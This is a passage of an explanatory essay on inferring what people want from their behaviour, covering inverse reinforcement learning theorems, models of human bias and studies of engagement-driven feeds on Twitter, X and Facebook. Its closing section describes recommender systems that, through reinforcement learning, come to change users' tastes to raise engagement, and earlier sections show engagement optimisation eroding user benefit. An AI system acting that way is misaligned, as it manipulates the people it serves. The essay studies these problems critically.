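Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering how a machine would use the wants it infers. If the machine only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is a better one, but even a perfect model would "take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To improve on the expert, the machine has to leave out the expert's mistakes, so it needs a model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't test that model, because a description that treats the Doritos as a lapse and one that treats them as a treat may predict the same eating.

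He thinks the difficulty arises only for some tasks. Assuming that people mostly choose well and sometimes make mistakes is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect to find out what a person wants by asking what the brain is really optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by what a person wants.

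Asking people to rate a machine's behaviour, instead of inferring their wants from what they do, does not avoid this problem, because giving a rating is also an action that some planner produces. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) make the same point about current methods in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*: to learn a reward function that nobody can observe, a developer has to assume, openly or not, some model of how people arrive at the preferences they express. Ratings may well be better evidence, though, because people often approve of things they fail to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one of the drawbacks of learning from demonstrations.

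### What this leaves open about trained models

None of these theorems describes what is inside a system that has learned to predict people. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the whole policy at the start, so it has nothing to predict. A real predictor sees only a sample of behaviour and has to guess the rest. Keeping track of what people want may help it do that, as tracking regret could help the pantry. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually a much more compact description of a task than a policy is.

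The result about simplicity doesn't carry over directly either, since training a neural network is not a search for the shortest program. The theorems don't settle whether a network represents what people want, but they are relevant to how a researcher could recognise an internal state that does. Good predictions alone would not identify that state, or show whether a high value of it meant that the person wanted something or wanted to avoid it. The researcher would need to already know, or be willing to assume, what the person wanted in some cases.

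## Which assumptions about human error would make wants recoverable?

Since even a complete table of behaviour fits many combinations of wants and planning, an observer has to assume something about how people go wrong. The usual assumption is that people choose partly at random but favour better actions. On this account, which researchers call noisy rationality, a person takes each action with probability proportional to

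exp(b × reward)

Here b is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If b is close to zero, they choose almost at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always take the best action.

Suppose someone snacks on 80% of evenings. The odds of snacking are four to one, so

b × (value of snacking − value of abstaining) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

At b = 1, the observer concludes that this person values snacking 1.39 more than abstaining. At b = 2, the observer infers a difference of only 0.69 from the same evenings. Either way, the observer learns only the difference between the two values, as with a reward model's scores.

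Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists reached the same formula in a different way. In the economists' version, people always choose the option they like best, but the observer cannot see everything that affects what they like, such as whether they had a bad day. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the one given above. So the evenings without a snack may be slips or good decisions, and the formula is the same either way.

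A negative b would describe the anti-rational guest, who favours whatever is worse. Assuming b is positive rules that guest out, so the formula already contains a mild normative assumption. That assumption is enough for some purposes, such as modelling drivers, who take wrong turnings but don't keep repeating the ones they regret. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a model of this general kind to 110 million Google Maps trips, learning how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

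### Present bias

Someone with present bias gives less weight to anything that happens later. Suppose an evening snack brings 6 units of pleasure immediately and 8 units of harm later, perhaps from a bad night's sleep, and the person multiplies later effects by 0.5. In the evening, they value the snack at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so they eat it. That morning, both effects were in the future, so they valued the snack at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and would have preferred to go without.

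If this person's evening choices are also noisy, with b = 1, they will snack on about 88% of evenings. An observer using the standard formula will infer that snacking is worth 2 more than abstaining. But if the extra weight on the present is a mistake, snacking is really worth 6 − 8 = −2, or 2 less than abstaining. The observer's estimate has the wrong sign, and a longer record would make them more confident in it without correcting it.

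Psychologists often describe such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. At k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting, which cuts a reward's value by the same fraction for each extra day, is the only kind that never causes a reversal. Most methods for inferring rewards assume exponential discounting.

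Knowing how someone discounts does not tell an observer what they will do. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, each one step after the last. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person doesn't foresee this, so they join but never exercise. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway. All three have the same wants and discount in the same way, but only the resolute person would look to an observer like someone who wants to be fit.

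### Building the bias into the model

An obvious remedy is to include present bias in the model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this, partly because of cases like someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit.

Their program considers many possible people, each with particular tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which would probably have behaved as the observed person did. In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating at the doughnut shop instead. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From Alice's walk, the program infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer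 the cafe, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

In another test the person eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the long way round to the cafe on the other. A model without present bias infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. Both figures are close to 50%, and the program's rises if its prior makes very noisy choices less likely. The test shows that an observer can reasonably suspect that someone prefers what they choose less often, though three trips are hardly enough to be sure.

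The program has to assume that the person's biases are among those on its list and that their real preference is the one they would have without discounting. Evans and colleagues checked its answers against what other people infer because they had no better standard, and they called finding one a priority for later work.

A bias that the observer knows about can even help them work out what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could go after either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't show which it is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one they value more.

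But knowing the bias exactly is not always enough. Suppose the observer knows that the snacker halves later effects, and knows b as well. The evening choices then reveal only that

pleasure − 0.5 × cost = 2

A pleasure of 6 and a harm of 8 fit this equation, and so do a pleasure of 3 and a harm of 2. Snacking leaves the person worse off in the first case and better off in the second. A choice made in advance would help distinguish the two, because a sophisticated person might pay for a lock on the cupboard in the first case but would not in the second, unless they wanted the lock for another reason.

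Skalse and Abate prove that some loophole of this kind nearly always remains. Their theorem covers noisy versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute person, in almost any environment where the person's choices matter and end after a limited number of steps. Every reward function has a rival that produces the same behaviour in that person but implies a different best course for someone who discounts exponentially at a given rate, unless the person's discounting over the first step exactly matches that rate. The theorem does not measure how contrived the rival has to be. An observer who assumes that nobody buys locks for pleasure can often dismiss it, but that is an assumption about what people want.

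### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed this behaviour to present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could write it again.

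Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version of their method, they assumed that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. In the other, they assumed that people are close to rational, and trained the network on simulated perfect planners before training it on real behaviour.

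Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, others were over- or underconfident, and others discounted hyperbolically. For each method, they measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, and how often the method predicted the person's next move after the walls had changed.

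| Method | Share of maximum reward, average over all simulated people | Moves predicted correctly, for perfectly rational people |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, knowing some rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting near rationality | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

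The method with neither assumption predicted behaviour best but was nearly useless for finding out what anyone wanted. Training had adjusted its planner and its reward functions together, so a reward function could give a high number to a place where the person didn't want to be, as long as the planner could turn that number into the right moves.

The reverse also happened when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of how a nearly rational person would plan. For the perfectly rational people, acting on the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum, but the method predicted only 25.7% of their moves. Several moves are often equally good, so high accuracy is difficult for any method. These are toy worlds with artificial people, so the percentages are weak evidence about real users. The results still show that the method that predicts people's moves best can be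 the worst at inferring what they want.

Learning the planner also reduced performance, because the network only approximates planning. Even for perfectly rational people, the two methods with an extra assumption earned about 86–87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and that for the foreseeable future a program would need to combine learning with some knowledge of human biases.

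### How wrong the model can be

Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this exactly for the standard models. Let π(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward they can expect if they take a and then choose perfectly ever after. An observer who wrongly assumes noisy rationality will still find the right best policies if and only if, whatever the person's rewards are,

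argmaxₐ π(a | s) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a) in every situation s

where argmax picks out the action or actions with the highest value. In words, the person's most common action in each situation must be the best one. (The proof also requires every action to have some chance of occurring, though Skalse and Abate think most sensible programs could do without this.)

The condition allows for frequent random mistakes. With two options, a person can choose wrongly 45% of the time and the observer will still learn which option is better. But the condition fails if there is any situation in which the person usually chooses wrongly, as with the evening snack and most of what people call bad habits.

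An observer may need to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, for instance to choose between two imperfect options. The noisy-rational model can still produce the right ranking if its value of b is wrong, but not if it contains any other error. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error, even if the observer wants only the best policies. Shah and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. When people were rational apart from random noise, assuming perfect rationality yielded 8.5% of the maximum reward, and assuming noisy rationality yielded 90.7%.

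None of the standard models can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount rate or is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers usually pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct results. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that an observer cannot count on this when using the inferred rewards at a different rate. However close the two rates are, behaviour at one always fits some reward functions that are as far apart as possible when judged at the other.

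This is a worst case. Skalse and Abate point out that some of the counterexamples disappear if the observer can restrict the possible reward functions in advance, for example to those that reward only a single event. The observer again gets an answer by assuming something about what people are likely to want.

### Wants, beliefs and practice

People also act on false beliefs, which can look just like odd tastes. The present-biased snacker eats because 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2. Someone with no present bias who wrongly thinks the later cost is 4 will eat just as often, because 6 − 4 = 2. So will someone for whom the cost really is 4. A lock would help the present-biased snacker, a fact about sleep would help the misinformed one, and more snacks would help the third.

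Evans and colleagues' program infers beliefs and tastes together, as people do. If Beth's detour takes her past a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When the researchers asked people to explain such walks in their own words, false beliefs and simple preferences were among the most common explanations, and the program also ranked these highly.

Rawat and Rust show how much researchers must assume beyond the data. With ten situations and two actions, a full description of how often a person takes each action in each situation contains ten independent numbers. By their count, the rewards, beliefs and discount rate behind it contain 211. Economists usually supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct, that the observer knows the discount rate, and that one action in each situation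 has a known value. Rawat and Rust call this last assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Anyone can get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it.

Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, which let them infer what the players believed about where to serve.

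Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a film recommender whose user is still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the user's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out which option is best, essentially by copying the user's latest choice, but not how much better that option is. To recover that difference, the paper assumes that the user settles into noisy rationality as their estimates of the rewards improve, and that the observer knows b and the sum of all the rewards. Neither assumption about the user fits the present-biased snacker, who loses 2 every time they eat and never improves.

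In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that several imperfect people share the same goal, and that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. They don't describe the mistakes themselves. Suppose one person always snacks and falls at most 1 short of the best result, while another never snacks and falls at most 0.2 short. Then snacking is worth between 1 less and 0.2 more than abstaining. Each new person can narrow this range, and they prove that with enough variety among the people, the range can close in on the right answer even if none of them is close to optimal.

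The difficulty is now in setting the limits. To say that someone loses at most 0.2 by abstaining, the observer must already know a good deal about how well abstaining serves that person. If the limit is too low, the method will rule out the true answer.

### Charity

All these methods assume that people mostly have sensible aims and pursue them fairly sensibly. Some philosophers argue that if this were false of someone, that person would have no wants to discover.

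Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. The same observations fit different combinations of meaning and belief, much as the same behaviour fits different combinations of wants and planning. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", they may have misjudged the boat or they may use the word differently. Davidson argued that the interpreter has to assume the speaker is right about most things, because a mistake makes sense only against a background of shared beliefs. In "Mental Events" (1970) he extended this to desires, arguing that we look for an interpretation on which the person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by our own standards.

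In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his head, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required the answer to make Karl's behaviour reasonable and to give him beliefs and desires that would make sense for someone with his history. In a later paper he compared two desires. One is for a long life. The other is for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. An interpreter should prefer to attribute the first. The same principle rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a perfectly rational person whose only wish is to do exactly what that person already does.

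Daniel Dennett tied wants more closely to prediction. We take what he called the intentional stance when we treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires.

If these philosophers are right, the host doesn't need to rule out an anti-rational guest, because someone who supposedly hates everything they seek out, work for and say they enjoy does not hate those things in any ordinary sense. It also follows that people's wants can't all depart from what is good for them, since an interpreter would then have no reason to call them wants.

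Davidson and Lewis are better read as supplying the missing normative assumption, charity, than as showing that behaviour alone determines wants. They also give a reason for thinking the assumption isn't arbitrary, which is that charity is part of what "want" means. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the impossibility argument, but the interpreter still has to bring the charity, because the table of behaviour doesn't contain it and "our own lights" are the interpreter's standards.

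The principle of charity also doesn't show that a good predictor must understand anyone. Dennett himself imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, without thinking of us as wanting anything. He thought they would miss a real pattern in what we do, but he didn't think this would make their predictions worse.

Charity is also least useful in the cases that matter most for the pantry example. It rules out absurd people, but the snacker with 6 and 8 and the snacker with 3 and 2 are both ordinary. An interpreter who charitably assumes the snacker plans well will conclude that the snack was a treat. One who charitably assumes the snacker has sensible desires may think no sensible person would give up a night's sleep for a bag of Doritos, and call the snack a lapse.

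## What do clicks and viewing time reveal about what users value?

Companies that run online feeds also need some assumption about their users' mistakes, and they usually assume that users don't make any. If people scroll for longer after a change to the feed, the company concludes that they like the new feed better. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask how badly this assumption could mislead a company whose only aim was to make its users happy. Their model is a mathematical version of the problem in the smart pantry paper, which all three also worked on.

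### Two systems in one user

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. One part of the user, called system 2, looks ahead and cares whether the visit is worth the time. The other part, system 1, reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how system 1 is likely to behave.

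Four numbers describe the situation:

- the value, v, is the average benefit to system 2 of an item it still wants
- the outside option, W, is what the user could get by spending the same time elsewhere
- the span, q, is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more
- the moreishness, p, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net benefit of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item appeals to system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W in lost time and brings nothing. So for anyone who opens the app,

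expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.8, so System 2 wants five items per visit and gains 0.6 from each. The company then makes its items more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness, p | Average session, in items | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
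| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

The company could also have lengthened sessions by making its items interesting for longer. With no moreishness and q raised to 0.875, sessions would again have averaged eight items, but the user's utility would have risen from 3 to 4.8.

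The company might not be able to tell which change it had made even from a full record of session lengths, because swapping p and q leaves the pattern of session lengths the same. Suppose v = 4, so that each item a user wants adds 3 and each extra item subtracts 1. A user who wants five items and gets drawn through one more gains 3 × 5 − 1 = 14. A user who wants two items and gets drawn through four more gains 3 × 2 − 4 = 2. Both users average six items per session, with the same spread of lengths.

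Longer sessions sometimes mean a happier user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold system 2's interest for longer while being worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If nothing in the feed is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users almost as well as maximising their utility would.

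A series that is hard to stop watching may also be a better series, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that value (v) rises with moreishness (p), so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. The user's utility then rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.87, where sessions are longest, at about eleven and a half items.

A company needs evidence from outside the sessions to find out which situation it is in. It could ask some users how satisfied they were. If span is greater than moreishness, satisfaction will rise with session length once sessions are long enough, and if moreishness is greater, it will fall. The company could use a small survey like this to judge how far to trust a much larger record of engagement. It could also count visitors, because longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign.

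In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. They also assume that users can accurately judge how much they gain from a visit, and that using the service doesn't change them. The last assumption leaves out addiction, in which past use alters what a person will enjoy later.

### Users who choose well

Engagement can mislead a company even if its users always choose what is best for them, as they do in the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024). On each visit, a user sees two items and picks the better one, or neither if they have something better to do. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few users and −1 to the rest, for an average of zero.

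Suppose one user in a hundred values niche items at 99. If the service shows everyone two popular items, users pick one of them on about 84% of visits, because the appeal of individual items varies. Offering niche items to the enthusiast can raise that user's rate only from 84% to 100%, which hardly changes the total number of clicks. But it raises the enthusiast's benefit per visit by about 97, which increases the average across all users by nearly 1, from about 1.9.

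Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a company maximises engagement by never showing niche items. They compare this with a policy that first shows every user one item of each type, then drops niche items for users who don't seem to want them. If the company values each visit 99% as much as the one before, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. The figures are 10.6% and 29.3% for a company that values only the current visit.

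These percentages describe the limit in which enthusiasts become vanishingly rare and their enjoyment grows to match, which is unrealistic for any actual hobby. When Besbes and colleagues simulated less artificial distributions of taste, the conflict appeared in some but not all of them. But the reason for the conflict doesn't depend on the exact figures. A click shows that a user preferred an item to the alternatives, but very little about how much. Someone who values niche items at 10 and someone who values them at 99 will both choose them practically every time, so a system could predict both people's clicks almost perfectly without distinguishing between them.

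### Separating value from temptation

Some researchers have tried to estimate what users value by combining data on what they choose with the ratings they give afterwards. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes each item with two numbers that vary from user to user. Enrichment is how much the user gets out of the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. In this model, users choose what to watch according to a weighted average of the two. Their ratings follow a similar average that gives enrichment more weight, because people usually reflect more when rating something than when choosing it.

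Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the choice score and three quarters of the rating. A film with a choice score of 6 and a rating of 4 then satisfies

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 6

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 4

The solution is an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7, so this film is more tempting than it is good.

But nobody observes the weights. If enrichment made up three quarters of the choice score and a quarter of the rating, the same data would give an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 3. Only the assumption that people weigh enrichment more heavily in ratings than in choices rules this out. The assumption that b was positive ruled out the anti-rational guest in the same way, and this one is about as plausible, at least for most people and most films.

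Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, where it produced more enrichment than recommenders that used only clicks or only ratings. They then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, and measured success in a simulated world built from their own estimates. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't check that assumption, which most needs checking.

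In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) look for a better signal in behaviour by modelling whether users come back. This makes sense if system 2 decides whether to open the app, as it does in the two-system model. But coming back shows only that the user expects a visit to be worth something. In the first table above, users keep returning as their utility falls from 3 to 0. In real life, people also return out of habit, or because a friend has sent them a link.

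### What Twitter users said they wanted

All of this is theory and simulation. To find out how far engagement departs in practice from what people want, researchers need another measure of what people want, and they usually get it by asking them. The answers, called stated preferences, are evidence about reflective preferences, though people don't necessarily reflect much before answering a survey.

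In early 2023, Twitter (now X) used an algorithm that ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithm's choices with users' stated preferences. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. That February, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

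The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary.

| Answer | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The user wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The author is angry, for political tweets only | +0.75 |
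| The tweet makes the reader angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet makes the reader happy | +0.12 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet improves the reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Judged by users' stated preferences, the algorithm was only slightly better overall, and it was slightly worse for political tweets. A chronological feed doesn't select tweets for quality at all, so an overall advantage of 0.06 is small for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement.

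Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had seen. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's selection. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both selections. The researchers found no significant difference between the two selections in how readers felt about either side.

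A ranking based on users' stated preferences would therefore have shown them less from their opponents, but just as much abuse of those opponents. This is an improvement if the standard is what users say they want. Someone who thinks people are better off hearing the other side's arguments will say that the new ranking served users' interests less well, even though it came closer to what they wanted.

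This part of the study was exploratory, and the small pool of tweets limits what it can show. Users might welcome polite tweets from their opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them because the algorithm had chosen half of it. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The study captured their feeds at a single point in time.

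### Some reactions say more than others

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the answer depends on which reactions a company counts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a language model identified in posts. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Users' values matched those in posts from accounts they followed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that users ranked lower.

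The users' own likes and reposts were not the cause. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, compared with 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts and −0.07 and 0.06 for replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They didn't test this causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

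If they are right, the replies may still be sincere. A person might answer a cruel post about refugees because they care about refugees, much as someone acting from commitment, in Sen's sense, does something they get no pleasure from. But the reply doesn't show that this person would like to read more cruel posts.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) propose more generally that an algorithm will misread people more when it learns from things they do without thinking. They test this by studying prejudice, because people tend to show more of it in snap decisions than in considered ones. In a laboratory experiment, participants chose between films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly gave the strangers names that suggested either the participant's own group or another one, and made some participants choose in a hurry. The hurried participants favoured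 recommendations from their own group, but the names made no difference to people who had time to think. A recommender trained on the hurried choices was also more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

The researchers then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns largely from scrolling, which is fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add, which people say they think about more. Users told the researchers how much they wanted to see each post or add each person. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. Posts from own-race friends in the bottom quarter of what users wanted to see ranked nearly as high, on average, as posts from other friends in the second quarter. The researchers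 detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. The pattern was the same in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

The laboratory experiment isolates the effect of haste better than the audits do, since the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways. But the audits suggest that the problem affects a service with billions of users. Agan and colleagues also explain how accurate prediction could make a bias worse. There is no way to know how many clicks a new post will get, so an algorithm uses the average for similar posts. If some users pass over some posts by members of another group, the algorithm may rank every post from that group lower, even for users who have no such bias.

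In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) adds that quick reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A company that chose its data to maximise predictive accuracy would therefore rely on the behaviour that reveals least about reflective preferences. Lerman offers this as a framework for research and doesn't test it, but it fits what Agan and colleagues found.

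The two audits disagree about whether ranking by stated preference shows people more from outside their own group. On Facebook, it would have shown them more posts from people of other races and religions, but on Twitter it showed them fewer posts from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference and not just a reflex. If so, slowing people down would not remove it.

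### Whether to trust what people say

Engagement carries information about what users value. In Agan and colleagues' audit, posts that users said they wanted to see tended to rank higher in News Feed, despite the bias. On X, people mostly like and repost things that fit their values. Engagement can also serve people well when they would otherwise be doing something worse. In some of Anwar and colleagues' simulations, where the items on the service were better for users than the alternatives elsewhere, a recommender trained on clicks did better than one trained on ratings. For someone who would otherwise be gambling online, a cat video that holds their attention may do more good than a lecture they will ignore.

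Stated preferences also have faults. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first film from Netflix when it still posted DVDs, and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that relied on stated preferences would have kept offering long, worthy films to someone who wasn't watching them. But the author later watched the film on a 15-hour flight, so they did want to see it, though apparently not on an ordinary evening when there was something else to do.

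People may also say what they think they ought to say, which is partly why economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers. For example, a white Facebook user might exaggerate their interest in Black friends' posts, which would make News Feed look biased even if it was following their real wishes. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have made the friend suggestions look biased too. This is a good answer for Facebook, but it is harder to give for Twitter, where users might be embarrassed to say they want angry political tweets. Such embarrassment could account for some of the 0.18 gap, though it wouldn't explain why the algorithm's tweets did slightly better overall.

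A deeper objection is that people can be right to value things they wouldn't endorse in a survey. After a night shift, a nurse might watch an hour of celebrity gossip and feel better for it, then answer "no" when asked whether she wants more. The two-system model treats everything she watched after system 2 lost interest as a pure loss, because it gives no weight to what system 1 enjoys. A hedonist would count that enjoyment. The nurse's answer may be a considered judgement about how she wants to spend her evenings, or it may only reflect a belief that gossip is beneath her. Neither her viewing time nor a survey that asks only whether she wants more can show which.

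## Do recommenders change the preferences they are trained to satisfy?

The two-system model assumes that using a service doesn't change what its users like. If that is wrong, a recommender can raise engagement by changing a user's tastes to suit the items it has, as well as by finding items the user already likes. Someone who watches a few chess videos may want more of them a month later, which helps a service that has many chess videos.

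Whether training favours changing people's preferences depends partly on how far ahead it counts their reactions. Engineers train a myopic recommender to get the best reaction to the next item it shows. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward, usually engagement, over a series of actions. The horizon is the number of actions that count towards that total.

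### When changing the user pays

Suppose content A earns 0.6 units of engagement per session from a certain user. Content B earns only 0.3 at first, but five sessions of it shift the user's tastes, and from the sixth session onwards it earns 0.9. Over n sessions, where n is at least five, the totals are

A: 0.6n

B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.9 × (n − 5) = 0.9n − 3

B's total is higher when 0.3n is greater than 3, so serving B pays only if the recommender counts more than ten sessions.

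| Sessions counted | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 |

Engineers often use a discount factor, which weights each session at a fixed fraction of the one before, instead of a fixed cut-off. B loses 0.3 in each of the first five sessions and gains 0.3 in every later one, so it wins if the later sessions carry more than half of the total weight. That happens when the discount factor is above about 0.87.

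Trial and error will favour B even if nobody intends to change the user's preferences, because runs that begin with five sessions of B end with higher totals. The totals would be the same whether B was an acquired taste like baroque opera or conspiracy videos.

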